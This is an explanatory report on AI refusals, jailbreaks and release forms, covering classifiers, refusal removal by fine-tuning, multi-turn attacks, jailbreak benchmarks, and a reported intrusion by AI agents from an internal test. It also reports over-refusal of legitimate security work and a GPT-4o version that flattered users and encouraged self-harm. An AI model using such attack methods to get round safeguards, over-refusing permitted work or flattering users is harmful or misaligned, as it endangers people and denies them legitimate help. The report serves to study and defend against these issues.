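# Jailbreak resistance in open, public and restricted AI models, and fair access to unfiltered AI

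## What are refusals, jailbreaks and unfiltered models?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain diseases, write programs and find flaws in other people's programs. Some of this help is dangerous if misused, so the companies that build the models train them to decline certain requests and add filters to block them. A refusal is when the model declines all or part of a request, or a filter blocks it. A jailbreak is a way to get the model to do what these measures are meant to prevent, without the company's permission. People loosely call a model "unfiltered" if it refuses few or no requests.

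How often people run into refusals depends on which version of a model they use. A company may have its model refuse a member of the public, answer a security team whose identity the company has checked, and answer its own staff with even fewer limits. Models that anyone can download are a separate case. People disagree about these differences because refusals also affect those with legitimate work in security or biology, while wider access to less filtered models could help criminals.

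### How a refusal comes about

Companies combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it uses refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of abuse. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses the same safeguards and adds access controls, which are rules on who may use a model.

Before release, a model learns from a huge body of text, and the company then trains it further to decline certain kinds of request. This training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, rather than adding a list of banned words. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of 2,390 real security requests three models from 2024 would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, predictions based on attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation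 scored 0.57, while predictions based on a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.83. Refusals seem to depend on how closely a request resembles harmful ones, so models also refuse innocent requests that look similar.

A classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design from Anthropic. The first stage screens every conversation using very little compute, because it reuses calculations the model is already making. Suspicious conversations go to a second check that is more accurate but uses more compute. Only the second check can block, so false alarms at the first stage do little harm. The system reads each answer as the model produces it, together with the request, because an answer in coded language can look harmless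 by itself.

When classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the user gets a notice and the request goes to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold so that classifiers block some requests it knows are probably benign. Anthropic calls this range of requests the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

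Monitoring can lead a provider to restrict an account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* apply to developers who build on its most cyber-capable models, and a customer can temporarily lose access if suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the customer's software labels each end user, OpenAI can suspend one person, after human review and warnings; otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. Customers can appeal. An account's record can also change the model's behaviour. GPT-6 Astra declines a broader range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, so two people can make the same request and get different results.

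### Four forms of release

"Publicly released" can mean that anyone can download a model's parameters, or that the company keeps the parameters and lets any customer send requests. "Proprietary" is also ambiguous, since it covers the chatbot on a public website, versions for approved customers and versions that only employees use. This report uses a separate name for each of these four kinds of access.

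- An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, is an example.
- A public hosted model keeps its parameters under the company's control, and any customer can reach it through an app or a programming interface. Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra have this form.
- A restricted variant has some safeguards reduced and goes only to users the company has approved. It may be the ordinary model with lighter safeguards or a model trained specially for the field; OpenAI offers both to security teams.
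- An internal version serves the company's own staff, for testing or for daily work.

A developer can release one model in several versions. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on the same day. It made Fable 5 available to the public with strong safeguards, and gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

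### Permitted answers and jailbroken answers

People discussing this subject often confuse how much a company wants its model to refuse with how hard it is to make the model break that policy. A model can refuse very few requests and be almost impossible to trick into answering those, or refuse many and still be jailbroken with a trick from a public forum.

An answer that a model's policy permits is easily mistaken for a jailbreak. The Stack, a technology news site, reported OpenAI figures showing that the restricted variant GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, such as developing chains of exploits, while the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. OpenAI built the variant to answer such requests for approved users, so these answers were not jailbreaks, although 95.0% would be a disastrous result in a jailbreak test. The figure also doesn't measure how well the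 variant would resist an attack aimed at something OpenAI still wants it to refuse.

Whether an answer counts as jailbroken therefore depends on who asked and what the company allows that person. For example, the same exploit code could be a permitted answer from Mythos 5 but a jailbroken one from Fable 5.

Anthropic also sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. Minor ones get only into the safety margin, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a wide range. When researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities in June 2026, Anthropic classed the technique as minor, partly because weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic was assessing a failure of its own product, and the US government had initially taken the report seriously enough to impose export controls.

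### One request, four forms

A hospital technician who finds a strange program on a server might ask a model what the program does. Security staff do this kind of work routinely, but the same knowledge could help someone build a better attack. OpenAI, in *Cyber Safety*, counts malware analysis as dual use, meaning useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. For Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic instead treats taking malware apart as benign and writing, improving or debugging it as prohibited.

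A public hosted model may still refuse to help the technician. Anthropic, describing its *Cyber Verification Program* in October 2026, warned that classifiers on its public models may interrupt malware analysis. A model may also refuse because of its training. The three models that Campbell and colleagues tested refused 34.3% of malware-analysis requests, all of which came from students defending networks in a sanctioned competition. Across all requests in the set, the models refused more often when students mentioned their authorisation. Account monitoring may also flag a technician who keeps submitting samples.

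Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, ran into this problem in July 2026, after an intruder's AI agents broke into its systems. Its staff needed to give a model large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code to work out what had happened. They first tried hosted models, which blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

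A restricted variant is the official way to avoid the refusal. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers malware analysis in its Defense Access tier. Organisations and individuals on paid plans can apply, though Anthropic warns that some blocks will continue after approval. OpenAI lists malware analysis under Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its own programme. In late November 2026, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra required the higher tier, Daybreak Red, which was not open to individuals. After approval, someone must also switch on the reduced refusals. A technician at a hospital with Red approval might therefore get an answer from Astra, while an independent researcher with the same sample might not.

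Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Axios, in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), described this as analysis without safety restrictions. Running the model locally did remove outside classifiers and account monitoring, but not the effects of refusal training, which are in the parameters and come with the download. Llama 3.3, the open-weight model in the test by Campbell and colleagues, refused 6.6% of the students' requests, compared with 10.2% and 19.5% for the two hosted models. However, whoever runs an open-weight model can retrain it to remove refusals without anyone's approval.

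The models that carried out the intrusion in the same incident were an example of the internal form. OpenAI found that they were its own models, running in an internal test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, all with reduced refusals on cybersecurity for the evaluation. The company decides which refusals to lift for internal use, and the hospital technician has no way to apply. Internal use does have its own controls. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring of all internal work in which the model uses tools, with alerts to people who can stop it.

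### How to measure refusals and jailbreaks

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under attack. If testers send 100 harmful requests, each altered by a jailbreak technique, and the model answers 8, the rate is 8%.

The share of test requests that a model answers depends on what the test counts as an answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), a language model checked each response against a list of topics that a useful answer would cover, and the response counted only if it covered a set number of them. Raising that number might lower the result from 8 requests in 100 to 3, although the model had not changed. The share also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Suppose an attacker can send each request ten times. If every try has an independent 8% chance of success, the attacker gets an answer to 1 − 0.92¹⁰ of the requests,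 or about 57%. But if the model always answers the same 8 requests and never the other 92, the share stays at 8%. A test with one try per request cannot distinguish these two models.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail for reasons of this kind. They liken the practice to comparing three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. The choice of attacks can also skew a result. OpenAI tested Astra with prompts that attacker models had written to break its earlier models, and it expected those earlier models to do worse on them. It also ran those tests on the model alone, without the classifiers used in the product. Disguising a request to get past a model's safeguards can also lower the quality of the answer. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two ways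 of disguising requests on Claude Opus 4, its score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

The rate of mistaken refusals is the share of legitimate requests that a model or its filters block. The students' requests were all legitimate, and the models refused 291 of 2,390, or 12.2%. Cunningham and colleagues report that their classifiers flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. The two figures differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 0.05% is a share of all requests, most of which have little to do with the chemical, biological and nuclear weapons those classifiers look for, and it includes correct blocks. At that rate, 500 requests in a million are blocked. If toxicologists sent 1,000 of that million and all the blocks fell on them, half of their requests would fail while the overall rate stayed at 0.05%. Neither rate measures the harm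 a refusal does, which is small for a curious reader and large for someone responding to a break-in.

A third measure is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one technique that works on most harmful requests in a whole domain such as biology. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI counts a technique as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the requests, and estimates what an attacker using its automated toolkit would have to spend to find one. A technique that works on 60 requests in 100 would not qualify, but it would under the definition Cunningham and colleagues use, which requires only a simple majority. FAR.AI warns that its figures assume a low-effort attacker and that experts can probably find many more jailbreaks. The estimates also cover only the cost of discovery. Once somebody posts a technique, other attackers can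 use it for almost nothing, so Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity has separate scores for how easily people can obtain a technique and what it lets them do.

### Degrees of "unfiltered"

Most models that people call unfiltered still refuse some requests. In the mildest case, a company loosens restrictions in only one field. Anthropic's verification programme, for example, covers cybersecurity, and even its highest tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent. Anthropic has separate safeguards for biology, and after revising them for Fable 5, it still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

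A company can also remove a whole layer of safeguards. By May 2025, Anthropic was giving some users, whom it vetted by hand, models without the usual output classifiers. Daybreak Blue similarly began by offering GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Yet Blue access raised Sol's completion rate on advanced requests only from 1.5% to 2.0%. For those requests, at least, nearly all the refusals apparently came from the model itself. A differently trained model completed 95.0% of them.

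The least filtered kind of model is the helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but never trained to refuse them. Companies normally keep these models for internal testing, to find out what a system can do before they decide what it should refuse. Outsiders can make something close to a helpful-only model by downloading an open-weight model and training it to stop refusing.

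## How does the way a model is released change what protects it?

Open-weight and hosted models go through the same kinds of training. What protects them afterwards depends mostly on who runs the model.

### From request to answer

The table shows what would happen if someone asked a hosted model or a downloaded copy for a working attack on a hospital's servers.

| Stage | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
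|---|---|---|
| Getting access | The company can demand identification or turn a customer away | Anyone can download the parameters |
| Before the model answers | A classifier can block the request | A classifier runs only if the user installs one |
| Inside the model | Refusal training, and any gaps the company left in the model's knowledge | The same, until someone alters the parameters |
| As the answer appears | A classifier can cut it off | A classifier runs only if the user installs one |
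| Afterwards | The company can log the exchange and suspend the account | The company has no record of it |
| When a flaw comes to light | The company can repair or withdraw the model for everyone | Existing copies go on working |

An attacker using a hosted model has to get past all of these stages and can lose their account for failed attempts. If they download the model instead, they face only the safeguards trained into it and can try in private as often as they like.

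Developers can publish classifiers along with an open model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes them as valuable but trivial for anyone who has the model to disable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) still considers them useful because they prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated attackers. Tse's co-authors include staff of Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.2.

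Z.ai also offers GLM models through its own service, where it can filter requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that those filters don't apply when someone runs the weights on other hardware, because the download contains only the model. Another company that sells access to GLM-5.2 from its own servers chooses its own filters, or none, so the same model can refuse a request on one website and answer it on another.

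### Why further training removes refusals

A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the long first phase of training. Refusal training is much shorter and leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares the effect of such later training to a wrapper around abilities the model still has.

Anyone who has a model's parameters can continue training it. Removing its refusals takes little training, because they only have to change how the model responds, not teach it any chemistry or programming. According to Casper and colleagues, further training has consistently undone leading methods of suppressing harmful behaviour within dozens of steps, a step being one small adjustment of the parameters.

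Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on common, harmless datasets eroded a model's safeguards. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own paperwork may end up with one that refuses less.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard set of attacks for comparing how well models withstand alteration. The team tested 21 popular open-weight models and got around the safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

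Size gives the largest models some protection. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer, and retraining it takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from altered frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But one such group can publish its altered copy for others to use. Casper and colleagues note that people have already trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

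### Repair and recall

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, because users have their own copies. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote their review.

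A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but the correction helps only where people install it, and attackers have good reason to keep the old version. Websites that distribute models can remove a dangerous version, which makes it harder to find but doesn't affect the copies people already have.

Developers of open-weight models have to find problems before release. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by the most a well-resourced group could get it to do through further training, whereas a company can judge a hosted model with its safeguards in place. Few developers seem to test open models this way. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

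Releasing a model in stages allows more time for testing. In August 2026, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It then widened access, including through its own API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, Z.ai could still have fixed the model or held it back.

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't guarantee that its refusals stay in place either. Some companies let customers train a hosted model further on their own examples, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override its refusals, though the company can still monitor those customers and end their service.

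### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The main alternative to refusal training is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. An attacker who obtains its parameters must then teach it that material, which takes far more work than training it to stop refusing.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons, using harmless questions and texts as a stand-in. They flagged training documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. In the strictest version, they deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents, and they kept those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550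 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks and showed little knowledge of the target subject. They stayed substantially resistant to learning it through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what the best later-stage defences withstood.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still not very many, since an attacker equipped to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding good training data may be harder. The stand-in dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous equivalent would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody yet knows how much of this data an attacker would need, so it is unclear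 how much protection the difficulty of obtaining it provides.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered more finely, removing individual tokens and keeping the rest of each document. An article on farming that mentions a disease could lose its medical phrases and stay in the training data. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

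The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When Rathi and Radford deleted whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did slightly worse in biology, but not in subjects further from medicine. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger than the ones tested.

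Rathi and Radford then trained the models on medical text to see how quickly they regained the knowledge. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the largest token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with "unlearning", a method that tries to erase a subject after pretraining. However, under every method they compared, larger models needed less retraining, relative to their original training, to catch up, though filtering weakened more slowly than unlearning did.

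Rathi and Radford found that a model can learn more easily to refuse questions on a dangerous subject when that subject has been filtered from its training data. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. They suggest that a model can easily tell text of a kind it has seen from text of a kind it hasn't. Filtering whole documents worked less well, because that model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

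### Where filtering falls short

A model that hasn't learned a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts would find hard unaided but trivial with the right scientific abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's processing of a chosen subject, largely prevented this, but no model withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. The models' ability to use supplied text matters more as they become able to search the web, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model.

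The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this may be because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, while a model can pick up a tendency such as abusive language from almost anywhere. Results on real products vary too. Casper and colleagues cite one study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and say that developers publish too little about their filters to allow a proper comparison.

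Filtering training data suits specialised biology models particularly well, because their developers can leave out whole categories of organism. The training data of Evo 2, a genome model, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

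### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is a harder case, because attacking a program draws on the same skills as writing or repairing one. Moonshot tried to limit hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The previous model, Kimi K3, had helped with offensive hacking without resistance when British and American government institutes tested it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

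*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting better at finding and exploiting flaws as training went on, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in mid-training, which follows the main pretraining, and in reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and learns from the results. The company removed the material from both phases and kept the general programming tasks.

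Moonshot then compared the model with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills. In the in-house test, each model received the source code of real software with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the uncut version succeeded on 90.5% of tasks, the released model on 81% and K3 on 33.3%.

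The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model is still far better at hacking than K3, having lost only about a sixth of the uncut version's gain. One likely reason is that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains, so the cuts couldn't remove what K3 already knew. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models from scratch. Moonshot's figures also don't measure how quickly someone could restore the lost ability with further training.

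According to Maier, Moonshot's stated principle is that open weights should not extend what AI can do in hacking; it did not aim to make the model harmless. Moonshot ranks K3.1 Pro behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. It also reports that another open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who wanted an open model for hacking could already get a slightly better one.

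### Training models to resist alteration

Researchers have also tried to make safeguards that survive further training. Some methods simulate an attacker's retraining while the developer is still training the model, and adjust the parameters to make the attack less effective.

The results have mostly been disappointing. Developers often report that their defences hold against thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best hold out for several hundred steps. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Part of the problem is that each method trains against a narrow range of attacks, and later attackers use different ones. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning hides knowledge more than it removes it, which would explain why the knowledge returns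 so quickly.

A newer idea is to confine a dangerous ability to a separate part of the model during pretraining. The developer could then leave that part out of the public download and keep a complete version for trusted users. Tse and colleagues report that this has worked only at small scale. Others propose encrypting the parameters so that the model runs only with an authorised key. Nobody has yet demonstrated this on a frontier model, and an encrypted model would no longer be open in the usual sense, since users could not run it independently.

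Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems. The most basic is whether making a model resistant to alteration can ever meaningfully hinder an attacker, given how cheap retraining is. Another is whether filtering can separate abilities as closely related as attacking and defending a computer network. Developers also don't know when a model might work out something dangerous from harmless documents. Most studies test safeguards only against further training, although compressing a model or merging it with another can weaken them too. After release, researchers struggle to trace which models descend from which, and Tse and colleagues say that some effort is enough to defeat current methods of marking a model.

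### The case for openness

Much of this evidence exists because the models are open. Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models for hidden weaknesses because they had the parameters, and outsiders can rarely do this with a hosted model. Sirisha Rambhatla of the University of Waterloo, who worked on that study, said that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models and that open models remain essential to research and accountability. Some research into how models work internally is impossible without the parameters. Thinking Machines, which develops open models, says in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that openness lets others inspect a developer's training choices. This is only partly true of most open-weight models, because their developers publish neither the training data nor the code.

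Privacy is a more practical benefit. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines, without an internet connection, so no patient record has to leave the building. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 after its break-in partly for similar privacy reasons and partly because it needed a model that would answer.

Open weights also make users less dependent on a supplier. A hosted model can change or disappear when the company tightens a filter, raises a price or suspends an account, whereas a downloaded model will work the same way next year. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, which gives users this security but also worries safety researchers. Users can also adapt open models to languages and specialised work that large companies neglect.

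Experts disagree about how far these benefits justify releasing a model with dangerous abilities. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that defences which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told reporters that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

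Some of the benefits don't require a public download. Developers can give vetted researchers full access to the parameters, or let approved organisations run a copy on their own machines, which would preserve most of the scrutiny and privacy. Users would be less independent than with a public download, since someone would still have to approve each of them. A single leak would also be as irreversible as a public release. Tse and colleagues recommend full open release only where the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone retrains the model to stop refusing.

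## Which models resist jailbreaks better when tested?

In tests during 2026, hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted jailbreaks much better than hosted models from Google and xAI, which makes Grok. The newest Chinese open-weight models could be jailbroken with attacks that took little time or skill. Keeping a model's weights private therefore makes strong protection possible but doesn't guarantee it. These results can't be combined into a single ranking, because testers use different attacks, test for different kinds of harm and disagree about what counts as a success.

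### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested AI models since 2023. Its staff pose as attackers, often working with the model's developer, and measure how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. To count, a jailbreak must produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

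The time needed to jailbreak a model varied widely. Testers jailbroke one leading model in 10 minutes with a technique that was already public. Another model, released six months later, took more than 7 hours and required a new technique. AISI doesn't name either model. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the institute's work, describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A company can therefore accurately report strong safeguards while someone posts a genuine, alarming answer from the same model online. Davies also found gaps between companies, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about 5 hours for the same kind of request.

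The published summary of the talk also says that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but it doesn't say which models it compares, and the ratio depends heavily on that choice. An open-weight model that took 20 minutes to break would be 15 times easier to break than a hosted model that took 5 hours, but only 1.5 times easier than one that took 30 minutes. UK AISI found that open-weight models took much less time to break than well-defended hosted models, but about as long as hosted models with weaker defences.

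More capable models were only slightly harder to break in a public competition run by AISI and the security company Gray Swan, in which people attacked many models. AISI compared the results with the models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that these scores explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance (an R² of 0.097). AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences.

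Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric", because it depends on who is attacking. Attackers also improve with practice, so the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours may understate how much the defences improved. UK AISI doesn't seem to have published a newer comparison in hours. In February 2026, it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can search for jailbreaks, expert time becomes a less useful measure of resistance.

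### The same attacks on four companies' models

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) names the models and attacks them all in the same way. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. In June and July 2026, the team sent the attacks to hosted models through the companies' programming interfaces, so the results reflect both refusal training and any filters the companies run there.

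The team tested the attacks with 360 harmful requests across five fields: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons, and hacking. Half the requests asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half made a harmful purpose plain. Trying every attack with every request would have cost too much, so the team worked in rounds. It first tried each attack on 8 requests from each field and dropped it for that field if it worked on fewer than half. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests, with the same pass mark. In the last round, an attack counted as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of all 72 requests in a field.

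| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points that random search had found. This kind of expertise produced no universal jailbreaks against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

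The technical report counts an attack towards the $58 figure for Grok 4.5 if it is universal in just one field. This supports a narrower claim than FAR.AI's announcement, which describes the $58 attack as working in every field. Hacking was the cheapest field to attack, at $24. In biology, the expert's attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

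The team also tested the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks in them either.

Other testers have found a similar order with other methods. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, publishes a monthly security index on which higher scores are better. In July 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08 and Grok 4.3 scored 16.25, the highest and lowest scores among the latest flagship models, although the flagships' average performance was much closer together. F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last among all the models on its leaderboard.

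### What the dollar figure means

FAR.AI's cost figure is the average amount an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. If 2 in 100 attacks work and each costs $5 to try, finding one that works costs $250 on average. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of 1,000 attacks succeeded and the cost figure was $278, which implies about $5 per attack. The full calculation also corrects for redundant attacks.

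This method fails when no attack succeeds, because it would require dividing by zero. Timm and colleagues instead estimate the least an attacker would probably have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. In a simplified example, suppose 3 in every 1,000 possible attacks work on a model. A random sample of 1,000 attacks would miss all the working ones only about 5% of the time. Someone who tries 1,000 and finds none that work can therefore be fairly confident that the true share is smaller, and that an attacker would need more than 330 tries on average.

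The $14,000 figure reflects how long FAR.AI searched, not the price of breaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A longer search without success would have produced a higher figure. It also depends on the cost of each attempt, so a model that is expensive to use would look harder to break than an equally resistant cheap one.

FAR.AI also left out the strongest kind of attack, in which a determined attacker adapts to the model's responses. All 1,500 of its attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, such as AISI's automated technique from February 2026, because they cost too much to run thousands of times. They also note that adaptive attacks can work particularly well on the best-defended models. The two zeros in the table therefore don't conflict with AISI's record of breaking everything it tests.

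When people checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the automated scoring had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If it missed successes evenly, an attack that really worked on 80% of requests would score about 61%, below the threshold. Timm and colleagues conclude that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but that the order of the models would stay the same.

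Unlike AISI, the team didn't check whether the answers were correct. It also tested models only in conversation, not as agents that carry out tasks. Because every request in the test was harmful, a model that refused everything would have gotten a perfect score. Fable 5 blocks many harmless security requests on purpose, and the test doesn't measure how that affects its users.

### Single requests and long conversations

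An attacker who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, build up to it gradually or change the subject. To study how much this helps, Cisco, a technology company that sells AI security products, measured how often single requests and attacks spread over a conversation succeeded against each model.

Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*. On average, jailbreak attempts succeeded 13.11% of the time when made in a single request and 64.21% of the time when made over a conversation. Every model was more vulnerable in conversation, where success rates ranged from 25.86% for Google's Gemma 3 1B to 92.78% for Mistral Large 2. Gemma 3 1B's rate may be low partly because such a small model lacked the ability to give harmful answers.

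Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 hosted models and found a less consistent pattern, as this selection shows.

| Hosted model | Success of single requests | Success of attacks in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
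| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

A model's single-request score can be a poor guide to how well it resists jailbreaks in conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked almost equally safe on single requests, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in conversation. Nova 2 Lite failed about a third of the single requests, yet it had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models in conversation.

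Grok 4.1 Fast has an optional reasoning setting that lets it work through a problem before it answers. In the two Grok rows, attacks in conversation succeeded about half as often with reasoning on. A company that builds a customer service tool on Grok might turn reasoning off to save time or money without knowing that this makes the tool easier to jailbreak.

Comparing the two studies can't establish that hosted models resist conversational attacks better, partly because Cisco measured success differently in each. In the 2025 study, it recorded whether the attacker had achieved its aim by the end of a conversation. In 2026, it counted individual attacks, averaging about 4.8 per conversation. If one of five attacks in a conversation succeeds, the first method gives a success rate of 100% and the second gives 20%.

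Cisco also changed the test material, sending each model 1,024 single requests in 2025 and 2,006 in 2026. In the 2025 study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, wrote the conversational attacks and judged whether they had worked. Even with identical methods, the comparison would be weak evidence of how much protection hosting adds, because the 2026 study tested the models themselves, not finished products with content filters.

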